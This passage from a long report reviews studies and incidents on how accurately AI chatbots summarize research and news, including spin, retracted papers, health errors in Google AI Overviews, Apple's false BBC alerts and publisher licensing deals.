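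The participants also chose the best wording for a result from a single study with a medium-sized effect. Among the people who made a choice, 64% preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic wording 52% of the time, explaining in one response that hedging "can dilute the message". DeepSeek chose it only 4% of the time, although it had rated generic conclusions as more widely applicable than ChatGPT-5 had. A chatbot's ratings of such statements therefore poorly predict which wording it will choose, and perhaps also how it will summarize a paper.

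The high ratings could also be partly right. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related research, which many of the human participants would not have known. Abassy and colleagues likewise found that models' acceptance of a generic statement depended most on whether they judged it factually true. Models also don't always overrate research when they are given more than one sentence about it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models appraised papers on microbes and cancer. When they disagreed with the experts about the strength of the evidence, GPT-5 tended to be slightly stricter and Gemini 2.5 models slightly more lenient.

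In 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee recommended that developers make chatbots summarize results in the past tense. But laypeople in the new study still thought that past tense conclusions applied widely, and the past tense lowered experts' ratings much more than laypeople's. A past tense summary would be more faithful to a medical abstract but might not give ordinary readers a narrower idea of the result. Stating who took part and for how long might do more, but the researchers didn't test that. They also showed each conclusion without context, and all their participants were from Western countries.

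### Scientists and journalists overstate findings too

Chatbots learned to write from texts by people, many of whom overstate research. In *Generalization bias in science*, Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue that scientists generalize from their samples automatically and often without enough evidence. The 88 abstracts from general science journals that generalized broadly are consistent with this, though nobody checked whether those generalizations were justified.

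Journalists and press offices also overstate findings. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that about 30% of scientific findings become inflated as they pass through the media. They also applied their own test to the published news versions of the 397 findings and found a change in certainty in 23.9% of them, about half GPT-5.4's rate and a third of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. The comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because the journalists had more context than a single sentence and were not trying to reproduce it exactly.

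Some coverage of the 2025 study also overstated its findings. Utrecht University said in a press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, that chatbots "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, but the study had measured the breadth of conclusions, not their accuracy. Live Science reported that Llama and other models were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings, but the researchers had not compared any Llama model with the experts.

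The human standard for caution may be changing as researchers use AI to write. *SciZoom* (2026) compares machine-learning abstracts from before and after chatbots became common. The frequency of words such as "may", "suggest" and "possibly" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Other changes in the field could have contributed, and the finding may not apply to other sciences. But if AI is making abstracts less cautious, a chatbot could summarize an abstract faithfully and still overstate what the researchers found.

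## Other errors in summaries of research

A summary can report a finding without overstating its scope and still mislead. It may make claims that its source does not support, or it may rely on a paper that is slanted or has been retracted. Most tests of these errors use medical texts and models from 2024 and 2025.

### Medical statements without support

Wu and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models 800 common medical questions. An automated system, SourceCheckup, then checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and cited sources from the answers to see whether each source supported the statement. Doctors' independent assessments backed up its results.

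Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources. Aral and colleagues describe this range as a share of "response statements", but it refers to whole answers. Even for GPT-4o with web search, one of the best systems in the test, the sources did not support about 30% of statements, and nearly half of the answers lacked full support.

Those last two figures suggest that unsupported statements tend to appear together in the same answer, as errors do in browser summaries. A reader who finds one in a medical answer therefore has good reason to doubt the rest.

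*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. Wu and colleagues tested whether sources supported claims. A claim that fails this test may still be true, and one that passes may be wrong for the user, such as an adult dose taken correctly from the cited page when the user had asked about a child.

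Newer products may do better. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that 11% of claims were unsupported in spring 2026, but it studied trending searches, and medical answers may be harder to support.

Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reported that a fifth of the health answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in one accuracy test were "highly problematic". *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that an audit of five chatbots, apparently the same test, used adversarial questions, which are worded to provoke bad answers. Everyday questions would probably produce fewer of them.

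### Exaggerated abstracts

Researchers sometimes describe a disappointing trial so that the treatment looks better than the results justify, a practice known as spin. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that found spin in about 60% of the abstracts of trials whose main result was not statistically significant. An assistant that summarizes such an abstract faithfully will repeat the spin.

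Yun and colleagues tested 22 models on abstracts from 30 cancer trials that had found no significant benefit on their main measures. They used two versions of each abstract, the original with spin and one that earlier researchers had rewritten without it. In one pair, a treatment was "at least as effective as" the alternative in the original conclusion and "was not more effective" in the rewritten one.

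The models rated how likely each treatment was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. Spin raised their ratings by 3.38 points on average. In the earlier study, where clinicians and cancer researchers answered the same question, spin raised ratings by 0.71 points.

The models also wrote plain-language summaries of both versions, suitable for a ten-year-old. Three models rated the treatments from the summaries alone, and gave ratings 2.47 to 4.32 points higher when the summarized abstract had spin. These gaps were close to those for the abstracts, so simplifying the text did not remove the spin. Yun and colleagues couldn't tell whether simplifying added any, and they didn't test how ordinary readers would understand the summaries.

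The two versions of an abstract sometimes differed in the results they reported as well as in tone. One abstract with spin reported that adding a new test to a standard examination had raised the detection rate from 11.4% to 14.4% among women with mildly abnormal results. The rewrite gave the rates for all the women, 19.9% and 21.8%, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 for the first version and 3 for the second. Part of that gap reflects missing information that no model could have recovered from the abstract alone. But the experts had the same information as the models, and spin affected them much less.

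The models could often recognize spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% of the abstracts correctly, and the models averaged 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. When Yun and colleagues told the models to look for spin before rating the treatment, the average effect of spin on the ratings fell from 3.38 points to 1.14.

That remedy worked less well on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. Correct labels for spin roughly halved its effect, from 1.99 points to 1.05, but labels the models produced themselves made no difference. The newest models in these tests date from 2024, and there is no comparable evidence that later models resist spin better.

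### Retracted papers

A retracted paper is one that a journal has withdrawn from the scientific record, usually because of errors or misconduct. The text often remains online, and other papers and websites continue to cite it.

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer, Hammer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. For each paper, the researchers asked for an overview of its topic, relevant articles on the topic, a summary of the paper, and whether and why the journal had retracted it.

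| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct, out of 15 | Papers that appeared in answers about the topic without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools at the bottom are sold specifically for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools rely on databases that their makers don't update often enough to include new retractions.

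The scoring counted an answer as wrong if it called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction, but counted an overview as correct if it didn't mention the paper at all. Copilot's low figure in the last column may therefore mean only that it found fewer of the papers.

*AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three models with one question about each of 93 retracted papers on stem cell research. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek based one. ChatGPT-4o was also the best at identifying the paper behind a question, so DeepSeek may have avoided the retracted papers because it failed to find them.

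Models without web access rarely identify retracted papers. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three such models on the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had received a lot of public attention. The models described 82% to 88% of the papers as not retracted, often because the supplied text didn't mention a retraction. When they did identify a retraction, they usually got the details wrong. For a retracted paper on superconductivity, Google's Gemma 3 gave data fabrication as one reason, while the journal's notice cited doubts about the origin of the materials and the processing of the data.

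Training data is a likely cause of these errors. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) estimated that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. The collection does not mention the retraction for 79% of them.

Gracia also tested whether models use a correction when they can see it, using European Union laws instead of papers. Five models had to choose between the original and corrected versions of a passage. They chose the corrected version 53% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When each passage carried its date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. An assistant that attached a similar label to retracted papers might avoid many of these errors. Crossref, an organization that registers scholarly publications,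 already publishes the necessary data.

Chatbots are also unreliable at identifying retracted papers in a list of references. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which 21 chatbots received a list of 132 publications, including 50 retracted papers and 50 valid ones by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly labeled almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of papers by other people named Boldt. The author's reputation may partly explain the chatbots' answers.

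Web access can help AI tools detect retractions. Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?* tested eight research tools on a well-publicized retracted paper about mentoring. Some flagged the retraction, including the web-based "deep research" modes of general assistants. Retractions of obscure papers are harder to detect because fewer web pages discuss them. In the test of nine tools, ChatGPT 5 handled two more papers correctly than ChatGPT 4, but the test included only 15 papers, so this is weak evidence that newer models have improved.

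A summary that doesn't mention a paper's retraction won't always leave the reader with a false belief, since a plagiarized finding, for example, may well be true. In Gracia's data, the retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27% of the papers, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%. Readers can't judge whether to trust a finding unless they know about the retraction.

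### Missing limitations

Readers of a summary also need to know a study's weaknesses. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, tested whether models can find them. They used GPT-4o to plant flaws in 500 papers on language processing, for example by removing an important comparison or substituting an unsuitable dataset. People then checked the resulting 1,000 test cases. Each model could name up to three limitations and succeeded if one matched the type of flaw planted.

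| | Flaws found | With a search of related papers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 86.0% | |
| MARG, a system of several cooperating models | 68.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.0% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.1% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.7% | 48.1% |

GPT-4o, the best single model, missed about half of the flaws, although Xu and colleagues say people consider them very obvious. Searching for related papers helped because those papers showed which comparisons and datasets were normal in the field. In a small trial on biomedical papers, GPT-4o found 31% of the flaws without a search and 50% with one.

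Finding a hidden flaw is harder than summarizing limitations that researchers have stated themselves. An assistant that receives the whole paper, and not just the abstract, can repeat a stated limitation, such as a small sample. The results therefore show how well models can criticize research, not how often ordinary summaries leave out stated limitations.

The test also didn't measure false alarms, since every paper contained a planted flaw. Thelwall's 2026 study suggests that false alarms are a serious problem. Three models looked for "clear errors" in the methods of published papers from eight journals. Gemma 3 reported such errors in at least 97% of the papers from every journal, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS reported them in 58% to 95%, depending on the journal. Thelwall checked some of the claims by hand. Some were wrong, and others concerned minor details such as a missing decimal point.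 Only two of the 30 papers checked had plausible problems, and those were too complex to confirm.

A model that finds fault with almost every paper doesn't help readers tell weak studies from strong ones. Neither study tested the leading models of 2026, so they don't show whether newer models are better at this.

### Health answers in Google's AI Overviews

Aral and colleagues found that Google answered 58% of the health searches in their 2025 sample with an AI Overview.

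In January 2026, *The Guardian* reported that some health advice in Google's AI Overviews could put people at risk. Health charities and professionals had raised concerns, and the newspaper asked specialists to assess examples. One AI Overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. According to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026), specialists considered this the opposite of standard advice and thought it could increase patients' risk of dying. Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* explains that following the AI's advice could make patients less able to tolerate chemotherapy or surgery.

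Another search was for the normal ranges of liver blood tests. The AI Overview listed many numbers but did not account for factors such as sex, ethnicity or nationality. Someone with serious liver disease could have compared a result with the wrong range and concluded that nothing was wrong. The Express Tribune (2026) also mentions false information about women's cancer screening, which could lead people to dismiss real symptoms.

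*Google AI Overviews put people at risk of harm* reports that Google disputed the findings, saying that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that the answers linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. An incomplete screenshot can hide a useful caveat, but links to reputable sources don't help readers who don't open them.

The defence that AI Overviews recommend seeking expert advice also depends on whether people see that recommendation. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that Google did not deny that its disclaimers were missing when users first saw medical advice, or that they appeared below the AI Overviews in smaller, lighter type.

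Google stopped showing AI Overviews for the exact liver-test searches that the newspaper had highlighted. PrimeTel's *Google retreats on AI health summaries following accuracy alarm* reports that reworded searches, such as those with medical abbreviations, still produced the disputed answers for some time.

*The Guardian* looked for dangerous answers and did not measure how common they are. Measuring the harm they cause would be even harder. Menczer (2026) points out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that no record of such harm exists outside the companies' own platforms, so independent researchers can't study it. The article also acknowledges benefits, including plain explanations and better access for people who face language barriers. Liver UK (2026) reports that British health charities asked the government in November 2026 for safety standards and for monitoring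 of the effects on patients.

### Summaries by people and by AI

SciPak, a team of science journalists at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the publisher of *Science*, writes short briefs on new papers for reporters. From December 2023 to December 2024, the team tested whether ChatGPT could do part of this work by having the paid version summarize 64 papers. They chose many papers with difficult features, such as heavy jargon or controversial findings. The writers who had already written briefs on those papers judged the summaries.

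The summaries averaged 2.26 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how well they could blend in with the team's own briefs. ChatGPT could imitate the structure of a brief, but it sometimes confused correlation with causation or left out necessary context. The writers concluded that checking its drafts would take at least as much effort as writing from scratch. They knew which summaries were ChatGPT's and had an interest in the outcome. The models they used, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are well out of date.

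AI did better in a larger test of a narrower task. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) had five openly available models condense 35,621 abstracts, mostly from biology and medicine, into very short summaries. They compared the summaries with notes of about 25 words that researchers had written on the same papers for the reference lists of review articles. Some of the models matched the researchers at picking out the important information.

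However, the models' summaries were harder to read. By one standard formula, the researchers' notes required about 15 years of American schooling and the original abstracts about 16, while the models' averages ranged from 18 to 24. Such formulas mainly measure word and sentence length. The instructions may explain some of the difference, since they gave the models five expert notes to imitate but did not ask for plain language. Lyu and Ke compared wording, structure and content but did not check the summaries for factual errors, so a model could have matched the researchers' notes on these measures while repeating an abstract's spin.

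## Publisher agreements and integrations

AI companies pay many publishers for the use of their work, and some claim that these agreements make answers more accurate. The *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026), by OtterlyAI and PressRanger, which sell public relations tools, counted 91 agreements covering 314 websites up to 28 July 2026. Other publishers refuse access, and some have built their own AI products. These arrangements affect different steps in producing an answer, so they can't all prevent the same errors.

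### What each arrangement changes

A training licence lets a company use a publisher's text to build a model. The model learns from the text but can't look it up later. In November 2024, Microsoft bought training rights to non-fiction books from HarperCollins for $5,000 a title, according to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025). News agencies entered this market early. The Associated Press agreed to license stories to OpenAI in July 2023, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). Such licences might help a model answer background questions, but they can't help it answer questions about today's news.

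For current events, an assistant needs permission to retrieve and display new articles. *The Guardian* has such an agreement with OpenAI, which pays to use its journalism in ChatGPT as short summaries and extracts, with credit (Tobitt, *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, January 2026). The model still writes the summary, so it can drop a qualification or mix up two speakers.

With a live feed, the publisher sends its articles directly to the AI company, so the assistant doesn't have to find them on the open web. In January 2025, the French company Mistral AI agreed to connect its assistant, Le Chat, to the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP). According to McKay's *Mistral and AFP Partner to Bring Reliable News to Le Chat Responses*, the feed supplies 2,300 stories a day in six languages and an archive going back to 1983. A feed should reduce retrieval failures if the assistant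 consults it.

Some publishers run chatbots on their own archives. Tani (2025) reports in *‘Iterate through’: Why The Washington Post launched an error-ridden AI product* that the newspaper launched one, Ask The Post AI, in February 2025 and that it can make basic errors. A chatbot that searches only one newspaper's archive can't cite a satirical site by mistake, but it also can't find a correction that only a rival has published.

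Reliability labels add a rating next to the links in an AI assistant's answer without changing the answer. NewsGuard introduced such labels for ChatGPT and Gemini in May 2026.

Publishers that want to keep AI companies out usually start with robots.txt, a text file that lists the pages that crawlers should avoid, though compliance is voluntary. A site can also refuse to send pages to any visitor that identifies itself as an AI crawler. OpenAI uses a separate crawler name, OAI-SearchBot, for ChatGPT's search results, so a newspaper can refuse to supply training data and still appear in answers. Google offers less choice for Gemini. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) explains that one setting, Google-Extended, covers both training the model and supplying it with pages for its answers. The BBC was blocking the crawlers of Perplexity and other AI companies in January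 2026.

### Does licensed access make answers more accurate?

Mistral AI promised "enhanced factuality" when it announced the AFP feed, before users had tried it. OpenAI made a narrower claim, telling Search Engine Journal that it had worked with partners to make citations more accurate.

The argument for licensing is plausible, because most of the wrong answers in the February 2026 test of six chatbots came from missing or unsuitable sources. But the test also showed that assistants can often answer correctly without the original article. Its questions came from BBC stories, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet got about nine in ten right without ever citing the BBC. Grok 4, which cited the BBC most often, scored about five points higher. Suzgun and colleagues warn that models with freer access to the BBC had an advantage, so access may explain some of that difference. But for most questions, other outlets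 had reported the same facts.

In April 2026, more than a year after Le Chat's deal with AFP, NewsGuard tested the assistant on ten false claims from Russian, Iranian and Chinese sources about the war in Iran. For each claim, it asked a neutral question, asked a question that assumed the claim was true, and requested help spreading the claim. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation*, Le Chat repeated the false claims in 50% of its English answers (15 of 30) and 56.6% of its French ones (17 of 30).

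For comparison, the rate for leading chatbots was about 29% in NewsGuard's regular tests, which used different claims (NewsGuard, 2026). The agreement did not make Le Chat reliable on a subject that a news agency covers closely. But the audit can't show that the AFP feed was useless, because Le Chat may not have consulted it for these questions and might have done even worse without it.

Two older results also suggest that access is not enough. In 2024, the Tow Center found that publishers couldn't ensure that ChatGPT displayed their work correctly, with or without an OpenAI deal (The Decoder, *ChatGPT Search provides inaccurate sources even for OpenAI partner publishers*). The high error rate in the broadcasters' 2025 audit came after they had lifted their blocks on AI companies.

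A direct test would be to ask one assistant the same questions with and without access to a publisher's licensed articles, and have judges mark the answers without knowing which had used the articles. AI companies could do this easily, since they control what their assistants can search. Without such a test, the claim that licences improve retrieval is a reasonable guess, and there is little evidence that they make the summaries themselves more accurate.

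### More citations for licensed publishers

There is better evidence that publishers with OpenAI deals appear more often in ChatGPT's answers. OtterlyAI and PressRanger analysed 129.3 million citations from June 2026. On ChatGPT, each cited page from a publisher with an OpenAI deal received an average of 10.2 citations, 48% more than the 6.9 for news publishers without any deal.

Much of this difference may reflect the publishers' size and popularity. On ChatGPT, publishers that had signed only with OpenAI received 112% more citations per page than unlicensed ones. But they also received 45% more on other companies' products, where an OpenAI deal should make no direct difference. If size and popularity account for the same 45% on ChatGPT, the remaining advantage is about 46%. Publishers with Google or Perplexity deals had no such advantage on those companies' products.

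BuzzStream's March 2026 study, *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?*, gives similar reason for caution. OpenAI's partners received 28.5% of ChatGPT's news citations. But seven of the ten news sites cited most across all the products were OpenAI partners, so OpenAI had licensed outlets that its competitors' assistants also cited heavily.

In June 2026, lists of recommended products, buying guides and reviews received 58.8% of the citations to licensed publishers, while dated news articles received 5.1%. A deal can therefore bring a publisher many citations without affecting how ChatGPT summarizes its reporting.

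Chatbots that cite sources more often are not necessarily more accurate. In the February 2026 test, GPT-5 linked to a source in 97.8% of its answers and Gemini 3 Pro in 84.7%, but Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate. Suzgun and colleagues found no significant relationship between citation rate and accuracy across the six models, although six models are too few to rule one out.

### Which British outlets ChatGPT cites

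The think tank IPPR examined how publishers' deals with AI companies and blocks on AI access affect which news sources AI assistants use. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate 100 news queries, which it put to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google in October and November 2025. It analysed more than 2,500 links in the answers. Google produced an AI Overview for 61 of the queries.

The Institute for Public Policy Research found that ChatGPT cited *The Guardian* in 58% of its answers, *The Telegraph* in 4%, *The Sun* in 1% and the *Daily Mail* in none. Neither ChatGPT nor Gemini ever cited the BBC, which appeared in 36% of Perplexity's answers and 52.5% of Google's AI Overviews.

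IPPR suspects that financial agreements help determine which outlets appear. *The Guardian*'s deal with OpenAI may well have contributed to its high share, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini also cited the newspaper in 53% of its answers. Blocking is a more convincing explanation for the BBC's absence from ChatGPT. OpenAI told City AM that it respects the choice of publishers "like BBC News" that don't allow ChatGPT to use their content.

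The sample was small, and IPPR acknowledges that the sources can "change overnight". Its figures are also counts of links, so they can't show whether ChatGPT summarized *The Guardian* better than *The Telegraph*. On average, a single outlet received 34% of each product's links to journalism, so someone who relies on one assistant may see the news largely through one newspaper's choice of stories. IPPR worries that smaller and local publishers, which are less likely to get deals, will become less prominent if licensed outlets become more so.

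### Apple's false BBC alerts

Apple's notification summaries put AI-written text under publishers' names without giving the publishers control over the wording. The feature was part of Apple Intelligence, which Apple launched in Britain in December 2024. In the week of the launch, the feature combined three BBC alerts into one that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the American health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The rest of the alert, on Syria and South Korea, was accurate.

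The false statement appeared under the BBC's logo, as if its journalists had written it. The BBC complained to Apple, saying that audiences had to be able to trust anything published in its name, including notifications. It also found an earlier case, from 21 November, in which a summary of *New York Times* alerts read "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. Alerts are already short, so condensing them further can easily remove an essential word.

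Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) describes two later errors in summaries under the BBC's logo. One announced that Luke Littler had won the world darts final before the match was played, and the other that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

Apple did not respond to the BBC's complaint until January 2025, when it promised an update that would make clear when AI had written a summary. Critics thought this inadequate because a label doesn't correct a false headline. After a further error involving *The Washington Post*, Apple turned the summaries off for news and entertainment apps on 16 January in a test version of its next software update, iOS 18.3. Summaries stayed on for other apps, with the text in italics. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, said Apple should not bring the feature back until there was "zero risk"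 of inaccurate headlines, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

Apple brought news summaries back six months later with no such guarantee, in a test version of iOS 26 on 22 July 2025. It released iOS 26 to the public that September. Users now had to choose whether to turn on summaries for news apps, and Apple warned them in red text that summarization "may change the meaning of original headlines" and that they should verify the information. 9to5Mac also noted an option to report problems to Apple. News summaries are now labeled "Summarized by Apple Intelligence".

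heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* showed that the test version still produced some strange results. A month after the public release, 9to5Mac had seen no reports of new controversies and thought the summaries had improved. That is encouraging, but it is not a measured error rate. Fewer people may also have been using the feature for news, now that they had to turn it on. And a warning to verify a summary does little for someone who glances at a locked phone and puts it away.

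### Errors in publishers' own products

Publishers that build AI products own the articles and control how the products use them, but they have run into many of the same errors. On 10 December 2025, *The Washington Post* announced Your Personal Podcast, which turns its articles into an audio programme on topics the listener chooses.

In three rounds of tests before the launch, testers judged between 68% and 84% of the AI-written scripts unfit to publish. The internal review that Tani obtained concluded that further small changes to the model's instructions were unlikely to help much. The product team still recommended releasing the podcasts, with a label that described them as unfinished and warned of errors.

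Staff found mispronounced words, misattributed quotations and quotations the AI had made up. The podcast sometimes presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own position. Some journalists said a reporter who made such mistakes could be fired. A spokesperson replied that the podcast was a test version and that this was how companies develop digital products.

The failure rates probably overstate how bad the scripts were. Testers had instructions to fail a script when in doubt, and one bad passage may have been enough to fail an otherwise accurate programme. Still, invented quotations are serious errors in any newsroom. Poor access to journalism can't have caused them, because the newspaper had all its own articles, so licensing the same articles to an outside company would not prevent this kind of error either.

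Human checking might make AI summaries more accurate. The Reuters Institute's *United Kingdom* reports that the BBC has piloted short "at a glance" summaries, written with AI's help, that remain under its editors' control. An editor can check one summary that thousands of people will read, but checking every personalized podcast or chatbot answer would take far more staff than any newspaper has.

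### Reliability labels inside answers

People who use ChatGPT and Gemini can see NewsGuard's ratings there only through its paid browser extension, because OpenAI and Google have not built the ratings into their products. Subscribers see a score next to each source an answer cites, with a link to NewsGuard's assessment of the site. When ChatGPT cited the Russian state news agency TASS in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, the extension showed a score of 15 out of 100 and advice to use "maximum caution".

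NewsGuard's announcement contains no evidence that the labels change what people believe or which links they open. People who pay for source ratings are probably more careful than most, so the labels may mainly reach readers who need them least.

The labels also rate whole websites, while many of the errors in AI answers concern individual statements. A reader could not tell from a high score next to a link to the Swedish broadcaster SVT that Gemini had attributed to SVT a position the broadcaster never took. The score might even make the false statement more convincing. The labels are likely to be more useful for propaganda outlets, which a reader may not recognize by name. Newly created partisan sites are harder to cover, because somebody has to find and assess each one before scoring it.

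NewsGuard has also launched its own chatbot, NewsGuard AI, which answers only from the roughly 12,000 sites the company rates as generally reliable. NewsGuard says the service compensates publishers. The restriction on sources should keep the chatbot from citing known propaganda sites, but the model could still misreport a reliable source.

### The publishers' dilemma

A publisher that blocks AI crawlers protects work it has paid for and keeps a bargaining position. If many reputable publishers do this, assistants may have to rely on worse sources. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites with those of known misinformation sites. Of the reputable sites, 60.0% blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so had risen from 23% in September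 2023.

Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites blocked ChatGPT-User, the name that ChatGPT uses when it opens a page for a user, while fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites did. Even so, among sites with a robots.txt file, more reputable sites (roughly 1,600 to 1,900) than misinformation sites (about 470) remained open to ChatGPT-User, because the sample contained far more reputable sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not test whether the difference in blocking made any assistant's answers worse.

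When a publisher blocks AI assistants, the harm to readers depends on who else has covered the story. In IPPR's test, ChatGPT could not use the BBC and relied mainly on *The Guardian*, Reuters, *The Independent* and the *Financial Times*, all reputable sources. Canadian publishers had no licensing deals with the major AI companies when Bridgman and Owen tested four models in early 2026, and several were suing instead. The models still covered the content of 64% of paywalled articles, compared with 70% of free ones, usually because they found the same story elsewhere. For widely reported news, then, withholding an article may not make summaries much less accurate, but it also gives the publisher little protection.

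In local news, there may be only one professional account of a council meeting or a candidate's record. If the newspaper that published it blocks the assistant, the next best source could be a party's press release or a partisan site like the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. People who ask the assistant don't know that the newspaper's account is missing from the answer.

An AI assistant may still cite a publisher that blocks its crawler. The BBC blocked Perplexity's crawler but was still Perplexity's most cited news source in IPPR's test. The internet company Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around such blocks. Perplexity told Tobitt that it respects robots.txt and that it had changed its agreements with the outside crawling companies it works with to ensure they do the same.

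Publishers had more to lose by refusing Google. In January 2026, they could keep their articles out of Gemini without affecting their place in Google's search results, but they could not do the same for AI Overviews. Britain's competition authority wanted to end this restriction. A small newspaper that relied on search for readers therefore had little choice but to let Google summarize its work, and AI companies were less likely to offer to pay for that work than for *The Guardian*'s.

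## Who should answer for a wrong summary

A publisher or researcher writes the source, a company provides the assistant that summarizes it, and a reader decides whether to believe the result. When the summary is wrong, each can name something the others should have done. Who ought to prevent and correct such errors is a moral question, and courts may answer the legal question differently.

### The provider

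The company that offers an assistant chooses its model, decides where it may search and which questions it should decline, and hopes to profit from it. The company can also measure errors better than outside testers can, because it has records of what the assistant retrieved. If responsibility belongs to whoever profits from a product and is best placed to improve it, the company bears most of the responsibility for a wrong summary.

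News organizations make this argument in a campaign called "Facts In: Facts Out". The EBU, the World Association of News Publishers (WAN-IFRA) and FIPP, an international media association, lead the campaign, which WAN-IFRA announced on 6 November 2025. InPublishing's *News providers worldwide extend invitation to join FACTS IN : FACTS OUT* quotes WAN-IFRA's chief executive, Vincent Peyregne, as saying that if assistants take in facts from trusted news providers, "facts must come out at the other end". According to FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN : FACTS OUT*, the campaign wants AI developers to respect five principles:

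- Use news content only with the originator's permission.
- Recognize the value of trusted news content.
- Make the original source behind any AI-generated content visible and verifiable.
- Reflect the diversity of the world's news.
- Work openly with media organizations on shared standards of safety, accuracy and transparency.

These principles mix the interests of readers with those of publishers. Permission and recognition would strengthen publishers' claim to payment, but they would not stop an assistant from misquoting a licensed article. Even the campaign's principle headed "Accuracy, attribution, provenance" requires only that readers can see and check the source, so an answer with an invented quotation and a working link to the article would satisfy it.

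Liz Corbin, the EBU's director of news, said the campaign was "not about finger-pointing", but also said the AI industry was not making reliability a priority. The EBU has since taken a firmer line. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU called for "enforceable accountability" from AI companies for the accuracy of AI-generated news, at a July event alongside a United Nations meeting in Geneva. Luis Jiménez of the EBU's Eurovision News complained that AI companies hide the bylines and editorial principles that let audiences hold journalists to account. In the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the broadcasters also stressed the need for continuing independent monitoring. The public would then not have to rely on the companies' own measurements.

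Providers can argue that they can't verify every source an assistant retrieves. An assistant may draw on millions of pages, and no company could check every death toll reported in them. Newspapers also print news agency reports that they haven't confirmed. A provider that had to guarantee the truth of every source might refuse to answer questions about breaking news, or use only a few large outlets.

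This is a good defence when the source is wrong, but not when the summary departs from the source, because the provider has both texts and can compare them. Xia and colleagues found in their browser study that a language model can do this fairly well. Checking every answer this way would cost money, make users wait longer and still miss some errors, but it wouldn't require the provider to investigate the news.

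Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, three American civil liberties and consumer groups, object to accuracy standards more generally. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), submitted to the Federal Trade Commission, they argue that accuracy has no clear meaning for a language model as a whole, any more than it does for a search engine's algorithm, because both choose from a nearly unlimited number of possible responses by guessing what the user wants. They add that developers make value judgments throughout a model's training, so there is no neutral version for a regulator to restore. The groups compare a government accuracy standard to an agency telling newspapers to change their editorial practices or carry a disclaimer.

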